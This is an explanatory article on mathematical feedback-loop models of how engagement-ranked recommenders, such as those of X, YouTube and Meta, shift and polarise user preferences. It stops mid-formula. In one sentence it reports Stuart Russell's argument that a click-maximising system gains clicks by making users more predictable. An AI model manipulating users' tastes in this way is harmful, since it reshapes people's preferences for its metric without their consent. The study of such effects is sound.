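# Feedback-loop models of how engagement-optimised recommenders and chatbots change user preferences

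## What is the feedback loop between a recommender and its user?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, songs or products to show a person, and in what order. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X all build their main feeds with one. These feeds rank items largely by engagement, measured by behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies or return visits. The system predicts how a person will respond to each item, shows the items with the highest predicted engagement, records the person's response, and uses it in later predictions.

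That cycle is a feedback loop because the result of each round becomes part of the input to the next. What people watch may also change their preferences, meaning what they are disposed to choose or value. A change in preference caused by what the system showed is called drift. Without drift, the loop would do little more than improve the predictions. With drift, the recommender changes the preferences it is measuring, so it is hard to tell whether a feed full of football reflects a user's love of football or caused it.

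### One post on its way through a feed

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2025. The post is a reply by a paying subscriber, on its way to a viewer who does not follow that subscriber.

When the viewer opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. The reply comes from an account the viewer doesn't follow, through a component that merges about 35 sources of posts by strangers. Filters then remove posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the viewer has already seen.

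Next, a ranking model predicts 15 probabilities for the reply: that the viewer will like it, answer it, repost it and so on. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one kind of response and w₁ is the number of points that the platform assigns to that response. The code multiplies the result by 0.75 because the author is a stranger to the viewer, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves it with 0.5625 of its original score. (Those are the defaults in the public code; X can run the live system with other values.)

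A post's ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each kind of engagement. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like (Bekavac and Mayer, citing an analysis by S. Messing). Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, and another has a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. If a like is worth one point, the first post scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154 and the second scores 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.31. The second post ranks higher despite getting fewer likes because it gets more replies, and the formula counts those replies the same whether they are arguments or conversation.

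The viewer sees the highest-scoring posts among advertisements and suggested accounts, and may like, reply, scroll past or block. The system adds these responses to the viewer's history, which the ranking model uses at the next visit, and also uses them to train the models that serve everyone. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, the models behind the Reels short-video feed change frequently as the system learns.

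Recommenders pool data across users because one person's record provides little evidence. Users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Platforms therefore also use data on how similar users responded to similar posts, so a user's feed depends on other people's clicks as well as their own.

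### What the platforms reward

A company may care about advertising revenue or whether people are glad they came, but its software has no measure of either when it chooses the next video. It does have a measure of engagement, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. The essay treats engagement as a proxy for the goals that the platform cannot measure item by item.

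YouTube's history shows how much the choice of proxy matters. In early 2011 its engineers set their machine learning to maximise clicks, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Views surged, but people hopped from video to video without finishing them. In 2012 YouTube announced that its suggestions would favour time spent watching, because the old design had rewarded videos that people clicked on but didn't keep watching. It later made the same change in search and summed up the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching". Under the new measure, a video still has to be opened to score, but a viewer who leaves after a minute adds only a minute to its score.

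Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find two explanations in the literature for the change to ranking by watch time. One is that watch time was a better sign that a video delivered what its title promised, and the other is that it converts more directly into advertising. Both can be true, and the change alone does not show which mattered more to the company.

Platforms have since added other measures. YouTube now gives its recommender two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. It lists watch history, likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys among its signals, but does not state how heavily it weighs survey answers against viewing time. For each reel, Meta predicts how long a person will watch and whether they will finish it, like it, hide it, ask for less of the same or carry on to the next one.

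X has disclosed more about the form of its ranking formula than about the numbers in it. In the 2025 release, all 30 ranking weights are set to zero, and the real values are not in the public code. X published new code on 20 January 2026, according to *X's algorithm source code drops*, a report in the marketing trade publication PPC Land. In the documentation of the May update, X (2026) again lists 15 predicted actions and a weighted sum. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The documentation omits the sizes of the weights, so an outsider can tell that X counts a block against a post but not how many likes would cancel it.

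These choices of measure reflect three meanings of "preference". A revealed preference is inferred from behaviour, such as spending forty minutes on fight videos. A stated preference is one the person reports. A reflective preference is one the person endorses after thinking it over. The three can differ in the same person. A man may watch gambling videos every night, truthfully say that they match his interests, and wish they didn't interest him.

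Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) is a rare measurement of the gap between revealed and stated preference. Meta asked randomly chosen users, while they were scrolling their feed, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they had just seen matched their interests, then converted the ratings to yes or no. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest marked as a match, only 48.3% (the rules' precision) were matches according to the viewer. Meta's figures for accuracy and recall imply that about 39% of all the surveyed videos were matches, so the old rules did only moderately better than a random pick.

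A model trained on the survey answers raised precision to 63.2%, and Meta now uses its prediction as one input to the ranking. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. These are Meta's own results. Because stated preference and engagement rose together, they do not show what Meta would do with a change that pleased people but shortened their visits. The survey question is also about matching interests, so it does not measure second thoughts like the gambler's.

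### The loop in equations

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe the loop as two coupled dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a rule that gives the next state of something from its present state and its inputs; two are coupled when the output of each is an input to the other. For one user and one recommender, with the letters slightly changed, the general form is:

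a(t) = π(e(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), a(t), w(t))

x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), w(t))

e(t+1) = h(e(t), a(t), y(t))

In round t, the user's state x(t) consists of their preferences and, in some models, their attention or decision to stay on the platform. The system holds an estimate of the user, e(t), and uses a rule, its policy π, to pick an item a(t) based on that estimate. The user's response y(t) is a click or a number of minutes spent. The noise term w(t) covers everything else that affects the user in that round, such as a bad night's sleep or an election.

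The function g maps the user's state to behaviour, the function f updates that state from one round to the next, and the function h updates the estimate. The recommender receives only y(t) and has no access to x(t).

Much of the disagreement about recommenders is about f. YouTube tells its creators that an audience's interests naturally evolve and that the system adapts. This account attributes changes in x(t) to w(t), the outside world, and omits the effect of a(t), the videos shown. A separate dispute is about the policy π, which can aim at the next response or at the total over many rounds. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a system maximising clicks would get more of them by making its users more predictable.

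Dean and colleagues illustrate the form with a bored viewer. Let x(t) be attention span and a(t) the quality of the video, with

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + a(t) and y(t) = a(t)·x(t),

where y(t) is watch time. Attention halves each round and good videos restore some of it. If the viewer starts with an attention span of 4 and every video has quality 1, watch time runs 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25. Software that treats the viewer as fixed would register declining interest in the videos, though their quality never changed and the whole decline took place in the viewer.

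### Three loops that leave the same clicks

The equations cover three processes that discussions of recommenders often run together. In the learning loop only the estimate e(t) changes, and the user's taste stays where it was. In the drift loop the taste x(t) itself moves in response to what the user sees. In the departure loop dissatisfied people leave, so the average over those who remain changes although no individual does. (In the vocabulary of Jiang and colleagues, a narrowing of what the system shows is a filter bubble and the reinforcement of a user's interest by repeated exposure is an echo chamber.)

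A hypothetical platform shows 1,000 videos in January, half about football and half about cooking, and receives 250 clicks on each kind. In February it shows the same mix and receives 400 clicks on each. Each of the three loops can explain the rise in click rate from 50% to 80%.

In a hypothetical example of learning, a platform has 500 football fans and 500 cooking fans, who click on 80% of videos about their own subject and 20% of videos about the other. In January it shows each person one video at random, so half get the wrong subject and the overall click rate is 50%. By February it has learned which subject each person prefers.

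Under drift, the same 1,000 people start with no favourite subject and click on half of the videos they see. The platform shows 500 of them football in both January and February, and shows the other 500 cooking. The January video increases their interest in its subject, and by February they click on 80% of videos about that subject.

The departure case uses the same fans as the learning case. The platform again chooses January's videos at random, but this time it learns nothing and repeats each person's subject. The 500 people who got the wrong subject quit, while the 500 who got the right one stay, open two videos each in February, and click on 80% of them.

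| Loop | Users in February | A given user's taste | Why the click rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 1,000 | unchanged | better matching |
| Drift | 1,000 | changed | exposure created the interest |
| Departure | 500 | unchanged | the unhappy half left |

Counting users would reveal the departures in this small case, but on a real platform new people arrive every day, so the count may hold steady. Records of individuals are more useful but can also mislead, because they contain responses only to items the system chose to show. In the learning case, a football fan who saw a cooking video in January and a football video in February seems to have become more likely to click. To detect drift, a researcher has to compare the same person's responses to the same kind of item at two dates. To attribute the change to the feed, someone also has to vary the feed at random.

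In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles and concluded that it is hard to establish causes from observational studies, while controlled experiments need access to users and recommenders that platforms seldom grant. Even in a randomised trial on a social network, people with the old feed still see and react to posts by people with the new feed, so the new feed also affects the comparison group to some extent.

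### Where a loop settles

If a user's tastes can change, we can ask where they end up. The terms for describing this come from dynamical systems theory, and one equation is enough to introduce them.

Let x be a user's leaning between two subjects, from −1 (only cooking) through 0 (indifferent) to +1 (only football). Suppose that the system knows the leaning exactly, so that the estimate drops out, and fills the feed in proportion to it. Exposure deepens the leaning by half its size each round, and satiation pulls it back by an amount that is tiny near 0 and large near the ends:

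x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5·x(t) − 0.5·x(t)³ + b

The term b is an outside influence, such as a campaign that puts football into every feed regardless of taste. To begin with, b is 0.

A fixed point is a state that doesn't change once reached. This equation has three, at −1, 0 and +1. A user who is exactly indifferent gets a balanced feed and stays indifferent. But a user who starts at 0.1 moves to 0.15, then 0.22, then 0.33, and after eight rounds is above 0.99. The fixed point at 0 is therefore unstable, since the smallest disturbance leads away from it. The one at +1 is stable. If something moves the user down to 0.8, the next two values are 0.94 and 0.995.

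The same loop can have positive feedback near 0, where it enlarges a deviation, and negative feedback near +1, where it shrinks one. An attractor is a state that the system moves towards from a range of starting points. Here +1 is the attractor for every user who starts above 0, and −1 is the attractor for every user who starts below 0, so two people with almost identical tastes can finish at opposite ends.

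A devoted cook starts with a leaning of −1 when the football campaign begins. A weak push, b = 0.15, moves the leaning only to about −0.79, however long it lasts, and the leaning returns to −1 when the push stops. With b = 0.25, the leaning can't settle anywhere on the cooking side. After nine rounds it reaches −0.10, and it returns to −1 if the campaign ends there. After ten rounds it reaches 0.09, and it continues to +1 even if the campaign ends.

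This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Removing the cause does not undo the effect, and returning the user to cooking would take a push of more than about 0.19 in the opposite direction, sustained until the user's preference crosses 0. If a researcher switches off the campaign after the tenth round and finds a month later that the user is still just as fond of football, this does not show that the campaign had no effect.

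## How can a system that only learns what users like make their tastes more extreme?

In the football example, the system only matched the feed to the user's leaning, and users still ended up at one extreme or the other. Many real recommenders share that design. They estimate a person's tastes as though those tastes were fixed, and any change the feed causes is a side effect. The mathematical models of this side effect agree that tastes can become extreme without anyone intending it, but their results depend heavily on how each model assumes exposure changes taste.

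### Interest that feeds on itself

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, represent a user's interest in an item as a number, μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if they dislike it. An item can be a single video or a whole category such as football. In their simulations, the chance of a click is σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% at μ = 0, 73% at μ = 1 and 95% at μ = 3.

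The simplest rule they study is linear. Each time the system shows the item, interest changes by

μ(t+1) = (1 + k)·μ(t) + b

Here t counts showings, k is the rate at which existing interest feeds on itself, and b is a constant push that doesn't depend on interest. For any k other than 0, the solution is

μ(t) = (μ(0) + b/k)·(1 + k)^t − b/k

With k = 0.02 and b = 0, each showing enlarges the user's interest by 2%. A user who starts at 0.5 reaches about 3.6 after 100 showings, and the chance of a click rises from 62% to 97%. A user who starts at −0.5 falls to about −3.6, and the chance of a click drops from 38% to 3%.

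The fixed point μ = −b/k is unstable when k is positive. With k = 0.02 and b = −0.004, it lies at 0.2. If one user starts just above it, at 0.25, and another just below it, at 0.15, their initial click rates are 56% and 54%, which a platform could hardly tell apart. After 200 showings, the rates are 94% and 8%.

If k lies between −2 and 0, the same point becomes stable. With k = −0.02 and b = 0.01, every user converges to an interest of 0.5, however often the system shows the item. Whether repetition leads to an extreme therefore depends on the sign of k, which is a property of the user. The recommender controls how many times a month the item is shown, and so how fast the user's interest changes. Jiang and colleagues conclude more generally that the user's internal dynamics determine whether interests degenerate, and that the system can only speed up or slow down the process. This holds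 for an item that stays in the feed. If the system stopped showing the item, the user's interest in it would stop changing.

### Weak and strong degeneracy

Real users don't follow a fixed rule, so Jiang and colleagues also let chance affect each change. They give two definitions of "extreme" that allow for this randomness. Let ‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖ be the distance between the user's interests at time t and at the start, across all items.

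Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim sup ‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖ = ∞ as t → ∞.

This means that the distance will at some time exceed any level one cares to name, though it may come back in between. Interest is strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim ‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖ = ∞ as t → ∞.

In that case the distance passes any level and eventually stays beyond it.

Their two theorems concern a single item that the system shows again and again. Write F(μ, 0) for the probability that a showing fails to raise the interest of a user who stands at μ. Theorem 1 requires a level m such that

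F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ m, and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ m,

together with a technical condition that F be continuous around a change of zero. In words, a user above m always has some chance of becoming more interested, and a user below m always has some chance of becoming less so. Interest is then weakly degenerate. The proof is short. Within any band of interest, however wide, there is a small but fixed chance that a long enough run of moves in one direction carries the user out of it. With endless attempts, such a run is certain to happen.

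Weak degeneracy is very easy to satisfy. A user whose interest rises by 0.01 when a coin lands heads and falls by 0.01 when it lands tails, regardless of the feed, meets the conditions of Theorem 1, because F(μ, 0) is then one half everywhere. This user's interest eventually passes any level, but it also returns to its starting point infinitely often. Nothing in this example reinforces the interest, so weak degeneracy can't be evidence of a feedback loop.

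Theorem 2 adds two conditions under which interest μ(t) tends to +∞ or −∞ with probability 1. The first is that no single showing changes interest by more than some constant c. The second is that, for some ε > 0, the average change is above ε for all sufficiently high μ and below −ε for all sufficiently low μ. The coin-tosser does not meet the second condition, because the average change is zero.

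Strong degeneracy is therefore the meaningful result, but its conditions come much closer to assuming its conclusion. They require that a user who already loves football gain, on average, at least a fixed amount of further interest every time a football video appears. A user who gets bored, or whose taste keeps returning to an earlier level, doesn't satisfy them. In terms of behaviour, the infinite limit means only that the chance of a click approaches 100% or 0%.

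### Perfect prediction is the fastest route

To compare recommenders, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user with 100 items. In each of 5,000 steps, the system shows five items and the user clicks on each with probability σ(μ). A click adds δ to μ, the user's interest in that item, and not clicking subtracts δ. They drew each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and the starting interests lie between −1 and 1. They ran the simulation 30 times for each of five recommenders.

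Two of the five are bandit algorithms, which must choose among options while still learning how good each one is. The table lists all five by how quickly they move the user's interests away from where they began, fastest first. The last column gives the effect of a larger fixed pool of items, measured after 20,000 steps.

| Recommender | Which five items it shows | Effect of a larger pool |
|---|---|---|
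| Optimal oracle | those with the largest δ | faster |
| Oracle | those with the highest current interest, which it knows exactly | faster |
| Thompson sampling | those that score highest when it draws a plausible click rate for each item at random | slower |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | untried items first, then those with the highest observed click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items | slower |
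| Random | any five | slower |

Under every recommender except the random one, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Interests change faster under these recommenders largely because they keep showing the same few items. If an item has a δ of 0.01 and the system shows it in all 5,000 steps, interest in it can move by as much as 50. A random recommender shows each item about 250 times, so interest in it can move by at most 2.5.

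This is why accuracy makes things worse here. The oracle perfectly predicts what the user likes now, which is what engineers ordinarily want. It picks the items the user is most likely to click, the clicks raise the user's interest in those items, and the same items rank highest again. A less accurate system sometimes shows items that the user ignores.

The optimal oracle differs from the others because it ranks items by how strongly they change the user. This ranking can't maximise long-run clicks for an item that the user dislikes at first, despite Jiang and colleagues' claim that the oracle maximises them. If δ is large and positive, the user dislikes the item more each time they see it and ignore it, until they stop clicking on it. Jiang and colleagues' own plots show interests moving to both extremes under this recommender.

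They also state that interest in every item in the simulation must tend to plus or minus infinity. This is true only for the half of the items with a positive δ. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest and ignoring the item raises it, which moves the user back towards indifference. With δ = −0.01, interest settles within about 0.3 of zero and would take more than 10²⁰ showings on average to reach 1. Such an item still meets the conditions of Theorem 1, which is another sign that weak degeneracy requires very little.

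### Exploration and new items as remedies

Exploration means showing items that the system doesn't expect to be the best, in order to learn about them. A lot of exploration slows the narrowing, but a little can speed it up, as Jiang and colleagues found when they added random noise to the oracle's ranking.

A hypothetical user with two possible items shows why. The user's interest in cookery videos starts at 1.0, with a δ of 0.001, and their interest in fight videos starts at 0.9, with a δ of 0.01. An oracle that shows one video at a time always picks cookery, so the user's interest in cookery rises very slowly and the fight videos never appear. With a little noise in the ranking, the system explores by occasionally showing a fight video. Each showing raises interest in fight videos by about 0.004 on average, so after a few dozen showings they overtake cookery. The system then mostly shows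 fight videos, the item that changes the user's interests faster.

The other remedy is to keep adding items to the pool. If a system never shows an item more than, say, ten times, interest in that item can't grow without bound. With five slots to fill in each round, a limit of ten showings requires one new item every two rounds. More generally, any fixed limit requires the pool to grow at least in proportion to time.

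Jiang and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps. When five new items were added at each step, interests levelled off under random choice, UCB and Thompson sampling. UCB always shows untried items first, so at that rate it never has to repeat one. Under the two oracles, interests kept growing more extreme at every rate tested, because an oracle keeps showing the items it already ranks highest instead of the new ones.

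The researchers also report that random choice and UCB stop the degeneration when the pool grows more slowly, with the square root of time. For random choice, this result seems to depend on the length of the run. An item in the pool from the start is shown about 130 times in the first 10,000 steps and about 1,800 times in the first million, so the user's interest in it keeps changing, but more slowly.

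It is harder to decide what counts as new. YouTube has an almost endless supply of new videos, but not of new subjects. If a user is interested in football in general, tomorrow's match is another showing of the same item. The remedy works in the simulation because Jiang and colleagues assume that watching one item has no effect on interest in any other. They list this assumption as a limitation, along with the fact that nobody can observe interest directly.

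### A user who is always ahead of the prediction

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, one researcher from Harvard and three from Facebook, also object mainly to treating items as independent. Recommenders generalise from one item to similar ones, and a model without similarity between items leaves this out.

They use matrix factorisation, a standard technique that describes each item by a short list of numbers, x, and each user by a list of the same length, u. For films, the numbers in x might stand for genre, length and language, and those in u for how much the user cares about each. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives a score, s = u·x. The system uses the score in two ways:

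predicted chance that the user likes the item = σ(s)

chance of showing the item = e^(βs) divided by the sum of e^(βs) over all items

The second formula is the softmax rule. A small β gives every item a similar chance of being shown, and a very large β makes the system show only the top-scoring item. After each response, the system adjusts u to reduce its prediction error.

The user's behaviour enters through a drift function, r(s) = 2.33·s·e^(−s²), which is positive for positive scores, negative for negative ones, and close to zero for scores far from zero. The true chance that the user likes the item is

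σ(s) + γ·α·r(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity, and α is a scaling factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1. (It equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones.)

When γ = 0.5 and a video has a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user likes it, but the true chance is 79%. If the system corrects its prediction to 79%, the score rises to 1.35, and the true chance rises to 85%. For a video with a score of −0.5, the system predicts 38%, but the true chance is 21%. The user's taste is always more extreme than the system predicts, and each correction makes it more extreme.

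Kalimeris and colleagues prove two things, provided that the items vary in every dimension of the description. The only fixed point is u = 0, where the system expects the user to be indifferent to everything. From any other start, u gets longer at every step. The second proof begins with the average update, which has the form

u(t+1) = u(t) + Σ c·s·x

where the sum runs over all items and each c is positive, because the gap between truth and prediction always has the same sign as the score. Multiplying both sides by u(t) gives

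u(t)·u(t+1) = |u(t)|² + Σ c·s²

The last term is positive unless every score is zero. The new list must therefore be longer than the old one.

The argument's only assumption about the user is that liking exceeds the prediction. If liking equalled the prediction, every u would be a fixed point. If users were always slightly less keen than predicted, small updates would shrink u towards zero. The result is therefore partly built into the assumption, but the theorem also shows that no selection of items, value of β or learning rate can reverse the growth once the assumption holds.

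The assumption also means that the user has no taste apart from the system's own estimate, because the true chance of liking an item depends only on that score. Even a lifelong football fan who opened a new account, with u = 0, would like football videos exactly half the time.

Growth at every step also doesn't imply growth without limit. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... keeps rising but never passes 2. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the rate of growth as an open question, and their drift function makes it very slow at the extremes. For a single item with x = 1, a learning rate of 1 and γ = 0.5, showing the item when its score is 3 raises the score by about 0.00002. The predicted chance of liking the item is already 95% at that score, so a user could stay near that level for tens of thousands of showings even though the system has no stable fixed point.

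In their simulations, u kept growing over 200 steps with invented items and 750 steps with films and songs. The film and song runs start from real ratings, but the drift formula generates every later response, so they aren't evidence that real people drift. The simulations do show how a rare kind of content can come to dominate a feed. Kalimeris and colleagues made 1% of 100,000 items "problematic", gave those items high values on every feature, and started with users whose preferences pointed in that direction. The chance of showing a problematic item rose steadily, even when they cut the share of such items to 0.1%. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones contributed to this rise, because liking them moved u the same way. Updating u more slowly weakened the effect.

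### Facebook's experiment with borderline videos

Kalimeris and colleagues also report an experiment on a large Facebook video recommender. They used a classifier to identify videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed but some users flagged as a problem. They then selected users for whom such videos averaged over 25% of what they saw in a week. Changing the learning rate, as in the simulations, wasn't feasible in a live system, so they multiplied the scores of those videos by 0.1 for the treatment group. The test ran for three weeks, with about 37,000 users each in the treatment and control groups.

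The groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at the start, and the treatment group saw progressively less as time went on. Its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, Facebook's plain-language summary, give the gain simply as 2%.)

Kalimeris and colleagues take this as evidence that echo chambers around particular kinds of content can harm the user's experience. The result shows that the ordinary ranking gave these users more borderline video than was good even for engagement, but not that it had changed what they wanted. Their tastes may have stayed the same while the system overestimated their interest in nudity, because people tend to click on it when it appears. The steady fall in exposure also has a simpler explanation, since users who are shown fewer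 borderline videos click on fewer of them, and the system then lowers its estimate of their interest. To test whether tastes had changed, Facebook could have restored the old ranking after three weeks and checked whether the treated users responded to the same videos differently from the control group.

### A learner and a user who both move

A user with a taste of their own appears in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2025), by Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. They keep the user's preference, ψ, separate from the system's estimate of it, θ. When the system shows an item with features w, the user moves part of the way towards it:

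ψ(t+1) = ψ(t) + λ(t)·(w − ψ(t))

This happens whether or not the user likes the item. The fraction λ(t) shrinks over time, roughly as ρ/t for some constant ρ, assuming that early experiences shape tastes most. The system is a bandit that chooses items by the softmax rule, with a steepness that Lankireddy and colleagues call a. With a higher a, the system explores less and relies more on its current estimate of the user's tastes (exploitation). After each response, the system fits θ to all the responses so far, as if the user's tastes had never changed.

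Chance affects both the choice of item and the response, so runs differ. To find where the system ends up, the researchers use stochastic approximation. They write the change in each round as a step size of 1/(t+1) times the sum of an average change and noise. The step sizes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so the system can travel any distance, but their squares have a finite sum, which limits the effect of the noise. In the long run, the random path behaves like the solution of a differential equation that contains only the average changes. Time in that equation grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so rounds 1,000 to 10,000 cover the same amount of time in it as rounds 100 to 1,000.

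In the equation, the estimate changes until it matches the user's preference, and the preference moves towards the average of what the system shows. Both come to rest when

θ = ψ = average item in the feed.

A system that wrongly treats the user's taste as fixed still estimates it correctly in the end, because the taste changes less as data accumulate. But the system has helped create the taste it learned, since the user's taste, once it stops changing, equals the average of the feed.

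The exploitation setting a decides how many such resting points there are. In a hypothetical case with one football item at +1 and one cooking item at −1, the average of the feed is the share of football minus the share of cooking. Under the softmax rule this equals tanh(aθ), which gives

dθ/dτ = ψ − θ

dψ/dτ = ρ·(tanh(aθ) − ψ)

with τ for the rescaled time. The resting points are the solutions of ψ = tanh(aψ).

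With a = 0.5, the only solution is 0. A user who leans towards football by 0.9 gets a feed that is 71% football. This is more mixed than the user's taste, so it pulls the user back towards the middle, and all users end up indifferent. With a = 2, there are solutions at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. Once the system has learned that a user leans towards football by just 0.1, it shows them a feed that is 60% football. The feed's average is 0.2, twice the user's own leaning, so it pulls the user further towards football. The leaning settles at 0.96, with a feed that is 98% football. A user who starts at −0.1 ends up with a feed that is 98% cooking.

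In this example, the switch between the two patterns comes at a = 1. Lankireddy and colleagues prove more generally that there is a single resting point whenever a is below 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is a measure of the size of the items' features. As a grows without limit, the resting points approach what the system would show if it always chose its top-scoring item. In their simulation with three items, users with different starting preferences all reached the same point at a = 7 but different points at a = 8. They also state that every resting point is stable, which can't be true when there are several. In the football case at a = 2, for example, the balanced point is unstable.

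In this model, enough exploration removes the extremes altogether, because users drift towards everything they see and a mixed feed pulls them to the middle. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, exploration only changes how fast a user with self-reinforcing interests reaches an extreme, and even a random feed eventually takes them there. But the mixed feed doesn't preserve users' original tastes, so a devoted football fan and a devoted cook end up with similar tastes. The speed at which users change relative to the system, ρ, affects the path they take but doesn't move the resting points.

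### Many users in one system

Lankireddy and colleagues then let many users share one estimate, as real platforms do when they pool data. The system infers each user's preferences from a list of that user's attributes.

An occasional visitor can acquire the tastes of a frequent visitor with similar attributes. In a simulation with three users, two had almost the same attributes. When one of those two made only 2% of visits, the system had too little data to tell them apart, so it gave both the same recommendations and their preferences became the same. When each made 49% of visits, the system learned the difference, and they ended up with different preferences.

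The researchers give two conditions, either of which lets the system learn everyone's preferences correctly. The first is that the system has as many attributes as users, with none redundant. The second is that the attribute lists lie on a common hyperplane, which a platform can ensure by appending the number 1 to every list. The second condition is far more practical with millions of users, but its resting points include one where all users have identical preferences.

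In their simulation of 100 users, all 100 ended up preferring the same item above the rest when the attributes met the second condition. With randomly generated attributes, about 70 did. The estimates could fit the whole population because users' preferences had become more alike. A platform that measured only its prediction error would see the error fall, but could not tell whether the system had learned its users' differences or removed them.

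## Which assumptions about how tastes change decide what a model predicts?

Jiang et al. and Lankireddy et al. reach different conclusions about a mixed feed largely because they make different assumptions about how users' tastes change. We can see how much these assumptions matter by having the recommender show the same kind of item in every round and varying only the rule for how the user's taste changes.

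### A user with an anchor

Suppose a person's opinion on some issue lies between −1 (against) and +1 (in favour) and changes by this rule:

new opinion = 0.1 × initial opinion + 0.8 × current opinion + 0.1 × recommended item

The person's opinion starts at 0.2, and every article in the feed stands at 1. The opinion moves to 0.28, 0.34 and then 0.40, in ever smaller steps, and settles where x = 0.02 + 0.8x + 0.1, at x = 0.6. This is halfway between the initial opinion and the feed because the two have equal weight in each update. The 0.8 weight on the current opinion affects only how fast the person gets there.

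*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) uses a rule of this form, with each article's position set at either +1 or −1. Some of its simulations use weights of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, and others use 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10.

The table compares this user with five others who start at 0.2 and see the same feed. (The scales differ between models. Under reinforcement, for instance, the number is an interest score with no upper limit.)

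| Rule | What each round does | After 10 rounds | After 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | adds 10% to existing interest | 0.52 | 23.5 | no limit |
| Mere exposure | closes 10% of the distance to the item | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Biased assimilation | turns the user towards an item they like, in proportion to the liking | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Anchoring | averages initial opinion, current opinion and item | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
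| Hedonic adaptation | returns the user to a baseline, here 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Satiation | removes 10% of existing interest | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0 |

After ten rounds, reinforcement, biased assimilation and anchoring all give preference values between 0.47 and 0.56. But under one of these assumptions the user's preference will level off at 0.6, and under another it will never stop changing. A short study could easily fail to tell the three assumptions apart.

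The limit of 0.6 also requires a fixed anchor. If the anchor moved 1% of the way towards the user's current opinion each round, that opinion would reach about 0.84 after 200 rounds and eventually 1.

### When the feed responds to the anchored user

The recommender in Rossi and colleagues' model chooses articles based on clicks and has no built-in preference for either side. It starts with one article from each side, tracks the share of clicks each side receives, and from then on shows the side with the higher share 95% of the time. A user with opinion x clicks on an article in favour with probability (1 + x)/2 and on an article against with probability (1 − x)/2. The article moves the user's opinion whether or not they click, because Rossi and colleagues assume that seeing the headline is enough.

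With the example's weights, the opinion of the user who starts at 0.2 can now settle around 0.55 if the articles in favour lead, or around −0.35 if the articles against lead. Early luck affects which side leads, since about one time in six this user ignores the first article in favour and clicks on the first one against. That lead can reverse, but if it lasts, the user goes from mildly in favour to mildly opposed. An anchor therefore prevents a runaway, but the outcome still depends on history.

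A stronger anchor reduces the number of people for whom both outcomes are possible. According to Rossi and colleagues' formula, when the anchor and the feed have equal weight, this group includes anyone whose initial opinion is within 0.9 of zero. When the anchor has twice the weight of the feed, the range shrinks to 0.45.

A feed that chose sides at random would get clicks on 50% of its articles and leave the user's opinion at 0.1 on average. The engagement-driven feed gets clicks on about 75% in the first outcome and 66% in the second, and in both the user's opinion becomes more extreme than it was at the start. Rossi and colleagues show that the higher click rates and more extreme opinions are linked, because users with stronger opinions click more reliably. If the recommender showed the less successful side 25% of the time instead of 5%, the user's opinion in the first outcome would fall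 from 0.55 to 0.35 and the click rate from 75% to 59%.

### Exposure and surprise

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) takes its rules for how preferences change from experimental psychology. A user's preference, π, and an item, v, are lists of numbers of the same length, and the user's rating of the item is π·v plus noise.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar:

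π(t+1) = π(t) + γ·(v(t) − π(t))

Under one rule, the user's tastes move a fraction γ of the way towards each item shown, whether or not the user likes it. Lankireddy and colleagues use the same rule, but with a fraction that shrinks over time.

Operant conditioning is learning from reward and disappointment:

π(t+1) = π(t) + γ·|s|·(±v(t) − π(t))

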